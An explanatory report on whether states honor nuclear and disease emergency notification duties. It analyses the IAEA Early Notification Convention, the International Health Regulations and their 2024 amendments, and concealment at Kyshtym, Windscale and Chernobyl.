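# Whether states honor emergency notification duties when disclosure is costly

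## What an emergency notification duty is, and how to tell whether it was honored

An emergency notification duty is a state's promise to tell other states or an international body when a defined kind of emergency occurs. Governments have made such promises about nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and missile launches. For nuclear accidents, the main text is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986), or Early Notification Convention. The IAEA receives the notices and passes them on. For outbreaks, the main text is the International Health Regulations (IHR), binding rules under which states report to the World Health Organization (WHO). The purpose is to give other governments time to prepare. A government that learns of a radioactive release before the cloud arrives can keep cattle and children indoors, and one that hears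 early of a new virus can get its hospitals ready.

The International Law Commission, a body of jurists that drafts rules for the United Nations, stated the duty in general terms in 2001. If a hazardous activity leads to an emergency, the state where it takes place must notify the states likely to be affected "without delay and by the most expeditious means". In its commentary, the commission explains that "without delay" means as soon as the state learns of the emergency.

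The state that has the information is usually the one that loses by sharing it. Laxminarayan and Malani (2009) note that a country that reports an outbreak may get medical help from abroad, but its trading partners may also close their borders to its goods and travelers, and the losses can be large. The benefit of the warning goes mostly to other people. Laxminarayan and Malani add that the prospect of such losses discourages a country from looking for outbreaks in the first place. Judging whether states keep their word under these conditions requires care about what happens between an event and a warning, what the state had promised at the time, and which events ever become known.

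### From the event to the warning

Five steps separate an emergency from a useful warning abroad, and the process can stall at any of them.

Someone local first has to notice that something is wrong, which depends on resources such as staff and laboratories. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, surveyed 56 field epidemiologists (specialists who investigate outbreaks) working in 19 countries and territories. Half rated a lack of staff as a high-impact obstacle to reporting, a larger share than for any other obstacle.

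The news then has to reach the national government through officials who may have their own reasons to stop it. In the same survey, 43% gave a high rating to fear of punishment or blame, and 39% to pressure not to report. One interviewee described a province that apparently kept a hospital's report of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, from the central government because the disease was not supposed to occur there and a case would have meant trouble for the head of the provincial hospital. The sample is small and self-selected, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how common these pressures are. Think Global Health, a health policy outlet, cites similar behavior in Brazil, where hospital managers reportedly suppressed clinicians' reports of infections spreading on their wards.

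Once the national authority learns of an event, it must judge whether the event meets the trigger, the test that determines whether a state must report, and somebody must approve the message. In the UK, which has no evident wish to hide anything, the protocol in the government's *International Health Regulations 2005* has the UK Health Security Agency draft the notice and the health ministry sign it off. The agency should send it to WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. In many countries, approval involves more people. WHO (2023) listed the need for approvals from parts of government outside health among the difficulties of the national offices that write to it, and said this delayed their messages.

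The fourth step is to notify WHO of an outbreak, or the IAEA and the affected states of a nuclear accident. Some governments leave this until last. An epidemiologist whom Talwar and colleagues interviewed described clarifying, confirming and responding first, then sending the letter to WHO after a week or two.

Finally, a state must send follow-up information. A first notice may contain little beyond a place and a time, and without this duty a government could meet its obligation by sending only that. Article 6 of the health regulations (printed with the 2024 amendments in the Dutch government's *International Health Regulations (2005)*) requires a state to keep sending the information it has on laboratory results, cases, deaths and control measures. The Early Notification Convention contains a similar duty.

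Two intervals matter most when judging whether a state honored its duty to notify. Internal delay is the time from the first local signs of an event until the national authority responsible for notifying learns of it. Disclosure delay is the time from then until the authority tells other states or the international body.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A farm worker falls ill with what looks like ordinary flu |
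| 6 | A district doctor records three similar cases and suspects a new disease |
| 9 | The district health office tells the province |
| 15 | The province tells the national health ministry |
| 16 | The ministry's experts conclude that the event meets the trigger |
| 20 | The cabinet approves a notice and the ministry sends it to WHO |
| 27 | The ministry sends laboratory results that it has held since day 18 |

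Internal delay here is nine days, from day 6 to day 15, and disclosure delay is five, from day 15 to day 20. The six days before the doctor became suspicious count toward neither, because nobody yet had anything to report.

The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Implementation Toolkit*, a guide for health authorities that want to measure their own speed, separates the day a disease emerged from the day somebody first recorded it. In its worked example, a boy in the Indian state of Kerala developed a fever on 29 August 2021, a clinician suspected the Nipah virus and sent a sample on 3 September, and health officials learned of the case on 4 September. Detection took five days and notification took one. But "notify" here means telling the health authority that must act, often a district office, and the toolkit warns against confusing this with notifying WHO. A country can therefore meet the one-day target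 without notifying WHO.

The split between the two delays follows a distinction common in research on outbreaks. Talwar, Katz and colleagues (2024) write in *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* that timely reporting depends on a state's capacity to get news up to the national level and its willingness to pass the news abroad once it knows. Internal delay is therefore roughly a matter of capacity and disclosure delay a matter of will, but there are exceptions. The province that blocked the chikungunya report did not lack capacity, and a ministry with two overworked staff and a broken computer may disclose late without hiding anything.

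The legal deadline covers only part of the delay. Under the health regulations, a state has 24 hours from its assessment of the event to notify WHO, so the ministry in the invented case had to write by day 17 and was three days late. But the rest of the world learned of the event only fourteen days after the first local suspicion. A government can also postpone the deadline by delaying its assessment. The annexes to the regulations, in the amended text from the Council of the EU, do require each state to build the capacity to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but a duty to build capacity is harder to enforce than a deadline.

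### Whether there was a promise to keep

A late warning violates a notification duty only if the state had agreed to one. Discussions of secrecy in emergencies often mix cases where the state had agreed to give warning with cases where it had not, but only the former can show whether states honor their notification duties.

In several of the best-known cases, no treaty required the state to notify anyone. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union and a reactor caught fire at Windscale in England. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. The Early Notification Convention came into force on 27 October 1986, after all three accidents. SARS, the lung disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003, was not covered by the health regulations then in force. According to *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a release from PAHO, WHO's regional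 partner in the Americas, the older regulations covered only cholera, yellow fever and plague from 1981. Arguably, unwritten international law already obliged states to warn their neighbors of grave danger, but no treaty set a trigger or deadline by which to judge the Soviet, British or Chinese governments in these cases.

Notice of accidents involving nuclear weapons has been mostly voluntary. Under Article 3 of the Early Notification Convention, states "may" report nuclear accidents outside the convention's main list, which does not include weapons.

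When the Fukushima reactor accident occurred in 2011 and when COVID-19 broke out, states already had binding duties to report such events. The United States and Russia also have a binding duty to notify each other of missile launches, but those are routine notices of planned, lawful activity. An accident notice reports something that has gone wrong and may embarrass the sender.

So Fukushima, COVID-19 and the launch notices can test whether states keep a promise to notify. Chernobyl cannot show that governments break notification treaties, because it happened before the relevant treaty existed. The states involved in SARS and the weapons accidents had made no such promise either, so these three older cases provide only a baseline for how states behave without one. Telling a rival about next week's missile test does a state little harm, so a long run of punctual launch notices is good evidence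 that hostile states can keep a channel working but weak evidence that either would use it to report a disaster.

A baseline also allows a comparison of conduct before and after a duty took effect. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) dated the milestones of 347 outbreaks and found a median of 20 days from the start of an outbreak to its discovery and 32 days to the first public communication about it. It also compared outbreaks before and after June 2007, when the revised health regulations took effect. The rate at which outbreaks were discovered was 84% higher after that date, but the speed of public communication did not change significantly.

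The data do not fully support the conclusion that the new rules made states better at finding outbreaks but no more willing to talk about them. When Kluberg and colleagues moved the dividing line to other years, the improvement in discovery was largest for 2005, two years before the regulations applied. This suggests that something else, perhaps the shock of SARS or the spread of the internet, caused much of the improvement. Their measure of "public communication" also includes news stories and postings by outside observers, so it records when the world learned of an outbreak, regardless of who reported it.

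### Silence, lateness, partial truth and denial

A state can fall short of a notification duty in four ways, and each requires a different kind of proof. The invented outbreak can illustrate all four.

Silence means that the ministry learns of the disease on day 15 and never notifies WHO. Outsiders can establish this only if they learn of the disease some other way and can show that the ministry knew. If the province never passed the report on, the national government did not know, and the failure was in the reporting chain below it.

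Proving that a notice on day 20 was late takes two dates, the day the authority knew and the day it told others. The second is usually public. Governments seldom publish the first, and may not know themselves when the earliest case occurred. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* reports that China notified WHO of SARS on 11 February 2003 and later acknowledged that the outbreak went back to 16 November 2002. Those two dates alone don't show how much of the 87-day gap was internal delay and how much was disclosure delay.

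Partial truth would be a punctual notice that mentions three cases when the ministry knows of forty, or that leaves out the nurse who caught the disease from a patient. This failing is the hardest to identify, because early information is often poor. The Early Notification Convention requires only the data available to the state at the time, so a wrong estimate made in good faith does not violate it. A government with something to hide can also use an exception in the International Law Commission's draft, which lets a state withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, provided that it cooperates in good faith and supplies as much as it can.

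Denial means telling others that the event did not happen or is harmless while knowing that this is false. Under the health regulations, when WHO hears of an outbreak from another source, it asks the state to verify the report. The state must send an initial reply or acknowledgement within 24 hours, along with the information it has. If the state denies the outbreak in its reply, investigators can compare that reply with the ministry's own records if they later obtain them.

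The four can occur in the same emergency. A government may stay silent for a week, deny a rumor, and then send a late, incomplete notice. A verdict of "complied" or "did not comply" leaves out most of what one would want to know.

### The cases that nobody counts

The known cases can't give a reliable rate of compliance, because they leave out both the worst failures and many of the successes. If a government hides an accident and no foreign monitor, doctor or archive ever reveals it, the case will be missing from every study of notification, even though it is the clearest kind of failure. Small incidents that a state reports on time also tend to be missed, because they get a short database entry but no books are written about them. The cases that remain are those that were serious enough to attract attention and that somebody failed to keep secret.

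Some data exist on notifications that hardly anyone outside veterinary medicine has heard of. *Factors influencing the timeliness of reporting highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreaks* (2026) covers 12,166 reports of bird flu in Europe between 2006 and 2023. States filed 74% of them within a week of the suspected start of the outbreak, though 10% took longer than 45 days and 1% took longer than 163 days. Delays also varied with the day of the week, which suggests office routine more than concealment. A reader who knew only about Chernobyl and SARS would guess that states behave far worse than they did here. But bird flu is a familiar disease with an established reporting routine, so these figures are weak evidence of how states would report a frightening new one.

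Unreported outbreaks can distort even careful statistics. Kluberg and colleagues drew their sample from the outbreak news that WHO publishes, so it could not include an event that never reached WHO. When they sorted countries into four groups by level of democracy, the median time to discovery was 17 days in the most democratic group and 10 in the least democratic. They saw no noteworthy trend across the groups, and perhaps some authoritarian governments really are quick to spot disease. But the same number would appear if such governments hid the embarrassing outbreaks they had been slow to discover, and only the quickly discovered ones reached WHO. The data cannot separate the two explanations. The incentive that Laxminarayan and Malani describe makes the problem worse, because a state that avoids looking for outbreaks has no knowledge to conceal, and so there is no evidence of concealment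 to find.

There are partial remedies. Other states can detect large missile launches with their own sensors, so the number of launches can be compared with the number of notices. Archives sometimes open. The Soviet government, for example, acknowledged the Kyshtym explosion about three decades late. In a single well-documented emergency, researchers can date each step and identify which ones took the most time, though this doesn't show how typical the case is.

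The known cases will still make discovery by outsiders look more dependable than it is, because researchers can study only concealments that eventually failed.

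## The trigger: which events must be reported, to whom and how fast

A state can lawfully withhold news of an emergency that falls short of the trigger. The wording of the trigger and who applies it therefore matter as much as the deadline. Under the Early Notification Convention, the state responsible for the facility decides alone whether an accident qualifies. Under the International Health Regulations, the state decides first, but WHO can consider reports from other sources and question the state about them.

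### The Early Notification Convention

Governments drafted the 17 articles of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) in the five months after Chernobyl.

Under Article 1, a state must report an accident that meets four conditions. The accident must involve a listed facility or activity. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must have crossed a border or be capable of crossing one, and it must be one that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The list covers reactors "wherever located", fuel plants, waste sites, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioactive materials used in medicine, industry and farming, and power sources on spacecraft. Read literally, "wherever located" includes a reactor on a submarine. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons remains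 voluntary under Article 3, although a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union covers some of them.

The fourth condition is the loosest. The convention does not define "radiological safety significance" or set a dose or quantity of radiation for it. Suppose a power plant vents radioactive iodine while the wind is blowing toward the border, and the regulator calculates that people on the other side will receive about as much radiation as they get from natural sources in a week. One government might notify its neighbor, because the neighbor would surely want to test its milk. Another might decide that such a small dose has no safety significance and keep quiet. The word "could" supports the first government's reading, but the second's is not obviously wrong. The 1988 US-Soviet agreement on launch notices avoids this problem because nobody has to judge whether a missile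 launch is significant.

Once an accident meets the conditions, Article 2 requires the state to notify the IAEA and the states that are or may be affected "forthwith". It can notify those states directly or through the IAEA. The notice must give the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. "Forthwith" is harder to enforce than a 24-hour deadline because the convention sets no number of hours and does not fix when the time starts to run. It could start when the accident happens, when the plant operator calls the regulator or when a minister hears of it.

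The fuller information comes next. Article 5 lists eight kinds:

- the time, place and nature of the accident
- the facility or activity involved
- the cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
- the general characteristics of the release, including its quantity and height
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it
- the results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures outside the site
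- the predicted behavior of the release over time

A state may supply this information in confidence, which limits what the recipients can do with it.

The convention gives no one but the responsible state a say in whether an accident meets the threshold. The IAEA's duties to pass on information begin when it receives a notice, and the convention does not empower it to request one from a government that has not sent one. Article 6 requires a state to answer an affected neighbor's questions, as far as is reasonably practicable, but only if that state is already providing information. If a neighbor's monitors detect radiation and the responsible government has never notified, the neighbor can ask what happened, but the convention gives it no right to an answer, and its only recourse is to open a formal dispute.

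A court could later find that a government had misjudged whether an event met the threshold, because in law the threshold is more than the reporting state's own opinion. Under Article 11, the parties must first consult. If they have not settled the matter within a year, either can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. A year is too long to help anyone in the path of a radioactive cloud, so the procedure could work only as a deterrent.

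Article 11 also lets any state opt out of both arbitration and the court. China did so when it signed in 1986, in a declaration that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulated. A later IAEA status list includes the same declaration by Argentina, and Uzbekistan opted out after joining in 2025, according to a treaty record for the convention. An opt-out applies in both directions, so China can neither be taken to court under Article 11 nor take another state there.

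Membership is less of a problem. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, four of them international organizations. Thirty-one of the countries, including the United States, Russia and China, have at least one operating nuclear power plant. The drafters foresaw that some nuclear states might not join. Under Article 8, a party that has no nuclear activities but borders such a state can ask the IAEA to study whether a radiation monitoring system would be feasible.

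### The International Health Regulations

States rewrote the health regulations after SARS, replacing a short list of diseases with a test that can apply to any event. The regulations also cover reporting within a country. Local health workers must be able to report essential information immediately, and the level above them must pass urgent reports to the national authority. A ministry has 48 hours to assess a report and another 24 to notify WHO, so it may notify WHO as late as three days after receiving the report.

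Annex 2 contains the test, which sorts events into three groups. States must always report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype or SARS. For a second group of diseases, including cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, they must always work through four questions. The third group is any other event that might be of international concern, including one of unknown cause, and the same questions apply. They ask whether the event has a serious public health impact, is unusual or unexpected, carries a significant risk of international spread, and carries a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify.

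The threshold for reporting is meant to be low. The state reports events that *may* be a public health emergency of international concern, and WHO's Director-General later decides whether they are one. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General makes the final decision after consulting a committee of experts. Notifying WHO therefore commits a government to much less than its critics at home might suppose.

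A hypothetical example shows how the questions apply when information is incomplete. Six adults in a port city have severe pneumonia. Three of them work in the same warehouse, and the health ministry has just received the first report.

| Question | What the ministry knows | Cautious answer | Reluctant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Two patients need ventilators and nobody has died | Yes | No |
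| Unusual or unexpected? | Tests for the usual causes are negative | Yes | Yes |
| Significant risk of international spread? | No patient has traveled, and nobody knows whether the disease passes between people | Unclear | No |
| Significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | No foreign government has asked about the cases | Unclear | No |

Two ministries can start from the same facts and disagree about whether they must notify WHO, without either lying about those facts. Under Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, a cautious ministry that answers yes to two of the four assessment questions must notify WHO within 24 hours, while a reluctant ministry that answers yes to only one does not have to.

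Two days later a nurse who treated the patients falls ill. The non-binding guidance printed with Annex 2 mentions cases among health staff as a sign of serious impact, so a ministry would now struggle to defend answering no to the first question. The nurse's illness also makes international spread more likely. If a laboratory then finds the SARS virus in one patient, the state must notify that single case regardless of how it answers the questions.

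The binding duty to notify is weakest during the two days allowed for assessment. When a state has too little information to complete the test, Article 8 provides only that it should keep WHO advised and consult it. New diseases usually begin this way, and a warning would be most useful at this early stage.

To answer the fourth question, a state must predict whether other countries will restrict travel or trade, which is the main harm it risks by reporting. An outbreak that threatens a country's exports is therefore more likely to meet the trigger, but it also gives the government more reason to answer no.

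### Reports from outside and limits on the reaction

Article 9 allows WHO to use reports from sources other than the state, such as a doctor in the port city or a local newspaper. WHO must ask the state to verify such a report under Article 10 before acting on it. The reluctant ministry must then answer within 24 hours, even though it had concluded that it did not have to notify WHO.

If the state also refuses WHO's offer to help assess the risk, WHO can share what it knows with other governments when the danger is large enough. The nuclear convention has no equivalent provision. But the doctor takes a risk, because WHO may keep a source confidential only where this is "duly justified".

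WHO can also learn of an event from other governments. Article 9 requires them, as far as practicable, to tell WHO within 24 hours of receiving evidence of a risk outside their own territory, for example when an infected traveler arrives from abroad. When the United States accepted the regulations, it narrowed this duty by interpreting "practicable" to exclude any notice that would undermine the effectiveness of its armed forces. Iran objected that most states had rejected this exception during the negotiations.

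The regulations also try to limit the harm a state suffers by reporting honestly. WHO may not make a state's own notice generally available to other governments until certain conditions are met, such as the Director-General declaring an international emergency or WHO confirming spread across borders. The IAEA, by contrast, must pass on a nuclear notice at once. The difference makes some sense, since a radioactive cloud can cross a border within hours, while an early health notice may concern a local outbreak that the state can contain.

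Article 43 limits how other countries can respond once they learn of an event. They may go beyond WHO's advice, but their measures must rest on scientific principles and the available evidence, and must not restrict traffic more than reasonable alternatives would. A country that turns travelers or goods away, or holds them for more than 24 hours, generally has to give WHO its reasons and must inform it within 48 hours of starting. It must also review the measure within three months. WHO can ask the country to reconsider but cannot order it to, so a government deciding whether to report has no way to make others respond proportionately.

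| | Early Notification Convention | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident on the list, with a release that may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" | One case of four named diseases, or two yeses in Annex 2 |
| Clock | "Forthwith" | 24 hours from the assessment |
| Who judges | The state responsible for the facility | The state first; WHO can question it, and the Director-General decides whether there is an international emergency |
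| Outside reports allowed | No procedure for them | Yes, and the state must answer WHO's request to verify them |
| Sanction | None; arbitration or the court after a year, unless a state has opted out | None; compulsory arbitration only for states that have opted in |

On paper, the health regulations are the stronger of the two texts, mainly because they legally require states to respond to questions from WHO. Neither text provides for a fine, a suspension or any other punishment for a state that conceals an emergency.

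### The 2024 amendments and the position of the United States

WHO's member states adopted amendments on 1 June 2024. The best known creates a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for an infectious disease that is spreading widely, or at high risk of doing so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The Director-General declares it, so it does not change when a state must report. The amendments also kept the 24-hour deadline and the four questions.

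Some smaller changes affect notification more directly. Under the older text, a state with too little information to complete the test "may" keep WHO advised, and WHO "may" share information about a state that refuses its help. The amended text changes both to "should". States also agreed to set up or designate a national authority to coordinate the regulations at home. They rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" covering events that fall short of an international emergency.

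The amendments also created a committee of all the parties to oversee how states carry out the regulations, but its founding article makes it "non-punitive" and limits it to consultation and help. In *WHO*, an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) argued that the draft rules for the committee's first meeting, due to open on 31 August 2026, would weaken the oversight that states were supposed to gain, though even the stronger committee they wanted would have had no power to penalize a state for failing to report an event.

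The amendments took effect for most states on 19 September 2025, but eleven had rejected them. Seven of these, including Germany, Canada and Brazil, did so because their constitutions required parliamentary approval first, and they planned to withdraw the rejection afterwards. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, appear to have had political reasons. For Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, the date was September 2026 because they had refused an earlier change that shortened the timetable. Parties to the same regulations can therefore be bound by different texts.

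The American rejection was a reversal, since the United States had started the amendment process in January 2022 with a broad package of its own proposals. According to a Reuters report in New India Abroad (2025), WHO's members had adopted the final amendments by consensus. The American objection seems to have been mostly about sovereignty. Health Policy Watch reported that the head of WHO thought the objection was based on inaccuracies. The outlet also quoted Lawrence Gostin, a law professor who helped draft the regulations, as saying they do not affect US sovereignty.

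The United States then left WHO altogether, completing its withdrawal on 22 January 2026, according to the US health department's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (HHS, 2026). *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026), from the blood-banking association AABB, adds that the government has stopped its funding, recalled its staff and begun to replace joint work with direct arrangements between countries. In an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026), Gostin doubted that more than a couple of dozen countries would sign such arrangements, or that China would be among them. He also argued that only Congress could take the country out of WHO. WHO (2026) regretted the decision and referred the issues it raised to its Executive Board.

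Whether the United States still has a duty to report outbreaks is less clear than either side's statements suggest. One could argue that the duty ended with membership, because the regulations bind WHO's members automatically unless they object in time. But a state can be a party without belonging to WHO, as the Holy See is, and Article 64 requires such a party to give six months' notice before it withdraws. The United States also accepted the regulations in a formal note of its own, and it cited their procedures when it rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025. No clause deals with a member that leaves, though the text arguably fits better with a continuing duty. If the duty continues, the United States must still notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment, under the regulations as they stood before those amendments. If it ended, the United States would have no deadline under the regulations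 for reporting a new virus in Texas, and WHO would have no duty under them to send Washington the confidential warnings it sends to parties.

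## Concealment before any duty existed: Kyshtym, Windscale and Chernobyl

Before the Early Notification Convention, other countries learned only what the government concerned chose to disclose about a nuclear accident or could not hide. The Soviet Union hid the Kyshtym accident for three decades, Britain disclosed the Windscale accident but withheld much of the explanation, and Soviet leaders kept Chernobyl secret from the world for less than three days.

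### Two accidents in the autumn of 1957

The accidents at Kyshtym and Windscale happened within two weeks of each other, both at sites that made material for nuclear weapons (Davies, 2017, *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*). At the Mayak complex near Kyshtym, in the southern Urals, a tank of radioactive waste exploded. At Windscale, in northwest England, a reactor core caught fire on 10 October.

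The Soviet government said nothing in public about the explosion for almost 32 years. In June 1989, it acknowledged that particles had fallen over about 400 square miles and that it had evacuated 10,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. According to Western accounts, thirty villages had vanished from Soviet maps. The authorities could move so many people without a public explanation because the weapons plant was secret and the country had no free press.

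Rabl (2012) writes in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* that informants and aerial photographs had given the CIA a clear picture of the accident by 1960. In his account, the US government kept quiet to protect the image of the nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford, its own plutonium site. American government laboratories played down the disaster when Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet scientist, wrote about it. Advisers later suggested that the CIA publish an unclassified account to correct exaggerated press stories, but CIA officials recommended against it in a memo.

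Rabl may overstate how much the Americans understood. That memo described the explosion of a waste tank as a reactor accident. *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, by Soran and Stillman of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, still described the event as an intelligence puzzle almost 25 years later. The motive for American secrecy is also uncertain, since a spy agency would probably have kept its photographs and informants secret whatever they had revealed. Still, a rival government knew of the accident and chose not to announce it, whether to protect an industry or an intelligence source.

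Britain could not have hidden the Windscale fire so easily. Radioactive iodine settled on pasture and passed into milk, and the authorities had to stop farmers from selling it. They eventually confiscated milk from 200 square miles of countryside (Flynn, 2023, *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*). Batten (2011) cites a report of the ban in The Times on 14 October, four days after the fire began, so any foreign government could read about it. Britain seems to have been open about the fire more because it had to ban the milk than on principle. The government covered up a strontium-90 leak from the site earlier the same year, according to Wikipedia's *Windscale fire*.

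Sir William Penney, who ran Britain's atomic weapons research, led an inquiry into the fire and reported on 26 October. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan did not publish the report. On 8 November he told members of Parliament that he was anxious to give them "the fullest possible information" (Hansard, 1957). He then presented a government paper containing what he called "a less technical version" of Penney's findings. The full report became public only in January 1988, according to a description on Bookmate, an audiobook site.

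Historians usually attribute the suppression to Macmillan's fear that disclosure would harm nuclear cooperation with Washington. Brown explains in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that a 1946 American law restricted the sharing of both civilian and military nuclear data. Macmillan had just been in Washington repairing relations after the Suez crisis. According to Daxue Sun, Penney's report linked the fire to the making of material for a megaton bomb, and Macmillan may well have worried that Americans who read it would doubt whether Britain was a safe partner. Trade may also have mattered. When a member of Parliament mentioned the export value of British nuclear power stations, Macmillan thanked him for the chance to repeat that such an accident could not happen in them.

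The Soviet government hid that an accident had happened, while the British government hid much of the cause of the Windscale fire. These forms of concealment harm different people. A neighboring country deciding whether to test its milk needs to know that a release has happened, how large it is and where the wind is taking it, but it can wait to learn why the reactor caught fire. People who run similar reactors need to know the cause, or they may repeat the accident. A cause established by an inquiry is also easier to hide than an accident, which others can discover by detecting radiation hundreds of miles from the site.

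### Chernobyl, hour by hour

The fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986, according to Reason's *Chernobyl Was a Communist Disaster Not a Nuclear One* (2026). Soviet officials gave times between 1:21 and 1:30 in their first papers. Staff had been testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started.

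News reached Moscow that night. Vladimir Dolgikh, the Communist Party secretary responsible for heavy industry, learned by telephone that the plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, had reported an explosion and a fire, with casualties, but had said that the fire was out and the reactor was apparently intact. Dolgikh immediately told the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, according to *From the Diary of Vitaly I Vorotnikov* (Vorotnikov, 1995). Vorotnikov was a member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Separately, Bykhov sent the KGB's Moscow headquarters an urgent message from Kiev the same day, titled *About the Explosion at Chernobyl NPP* (Bykhov, 1986).

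Written reports offered more reassurance. The first deputy energy minister, Makukhin (1986), wrote in *About the accident At Energy Block No 4 of Chernobyl NPS* that the fire was out by 3:30 a.m., that staff were cooling the core, and that health officials saw no need to evacuate anyone. The plant director, Bryukhanov (1986), wrote in *On the Accident at V. I. Lenin Chernobyl NPP* that the fire was out at 6 a.m. and that the situation in Pripyat, the town built for the plant's workers, was normal. He gave the radiation next to the damaged unit as up to 1,000 microroentgens a second, or 3.6 roentgens an hour. Higginbotham, in *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4*, judges that the director dramatically understated the danger. Two days after the director's report, the Politburo heard a figure nearly 300 times as high for the area around the reactor, 1,000 roentgens, presumably per hour.

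Moscow also flew out the first experts at 9 a.m. on Saturday and members of a government commission at 4 p.m. The commission's head, Boris Shcherbina, was in Siberia and arrived only late that night. At 8 p.m. the Ukrainian government secretly ordered preparations for evacuating Pripyat, with 1,125 buses. Vorotnikov noted that Moscow learned early on Sunday 27 April that the reactor was damaged after all and that radioactivity was rising sharply. The evacuation began that afternoon, about 36 hours after the explosion, but the government still made no announcement.

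On Monday 28 April the Politburo discussed the accident. The minutes, in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), are a working copy that a Russian archivist later published. Dolgikh reported that the reactor was lost. Ryzhkov said that the radioactive cloud had reached Vilnius, in Soviet Lithuania, the day before. When Gorbachev asked what to do about information, Dolgikh replied that they had to finish containing the source of the radiation. Gorbachev wanted a statement quickly, and several colleagues agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, long the ambassador in Washington, said the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko asked for wording that would not cause panic and suggested giving special information to friendly countries that had bought Soviet reactors. Gorbachev answered that the Soviet public should hear first.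 Nobody in the published minutes proposed telling Sweden, Finland or the IAEA.

That morning a radiation monitor had sounded the alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 60 miles north of Stockholm. The plant's managers suspected a leak there and sent away around 800 people, according to the Kyiv Post. Sweden's radiation protection institute heard of the readings at about 10 a.m., according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Chernobyl its impact on Sweden* (1986). High readings then came in from other parts of Sweden and from Finland, so the source was unlikely to be Forsmark. A Swedish defense researcher who normally monitored nuclear weapons tests concluded that the material came from a power plant. That conclusion and calculations of where the air had come from pointed to the area around Chernobyl, the Kyiv Post reports.

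The Swedish embassy in Moscow told Soviet authorities that a severe nuclear accident had probably happened in the southwest of their country, but the authorities denied it. *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant* cites embassy staff as saying that the denials continued until the government announced the accident on television at 9 p.m. Moscow time (7 p.m. in Sweden). The announcement came nine hours after the radiation institute first heard from Forsmark and almost 68 hours after the explosion.

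The news agency TASS issued the text, which the UPI report *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident* (Christensen, 1986) called unprecedented. The statement acknowledged an accident, a damaged reactor and some casualties, and mentioned aid to the injured and measures to deal with the consequences. The Macau Daily Times notes that it gave no casualty figures and few other details. A foreign government could not have used it to decide whether children should drink milk that week. TASS also called this the first accident at a Soviet power station, which excluded Kyshtym because that was a weapons plant.

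### Secrecy, false reports or confusion

False reports from lower-level officials explain much of what happened on the first day. Ryzhkov told the Politburo that Saturday's information had been fairly reassuring and changed only when the commission reached the site. Vladimir Gubarev, a journalist at the party newspaper Pravda, later complained to the party leadership that the radiation in Pripyat had been obvious within an hour. He also described local officials as unable to act without orders from Moscow, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019). It is harder to say whether Bryukhanov lied. His figure of "up to 1,000" is suspiciously round and may reflect the upper limit of an instrument.

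This explanation no longer works by Sunday, because Moscow knew early that morning that the reactor was damaged. The authorities evacuated a town of 45,000 people and then said nothing in public for more than 30 hours. In the terms used for later cases, the internal delay was a few hours for the explosion itself and about a day for its seriousness. The disclosure delay that followed was about 40 hours.

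Confusion explains some of the vagueness. On Monday Ryzhkov said the cloud was over Vilnius, to the northwest, while Marshal Sergei Akhromeev said it was moving south and west. Dolgikh told the Politburo that only 5,000 people remained in Pripyat, but Ukrainian officials had counted just 27,500 evacuees by the following morning, according to Higginbotham. With such poor information, leaders had reason to avoid specific claims about the size of the release or its path, but they could still have told Sweden that a reactor had exploded.

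Deliberate secrecy is therefore the best explanation for the silence of Sunday and Monday, though the direct evidence for those two days is limited. The minutes contain no order to deceive foreign governments, and most speakers who discussed an announcement wanted one soon. The minutes also don't give the hour of the meeting. If it took place before the Swedish inquiries, the leaders had decided to publish of their own accord, but if it came afterwards, Dobrynin may have been describing something that was already happening. In either case, he argued that the leaders should disclose the accident because concealment would fail.

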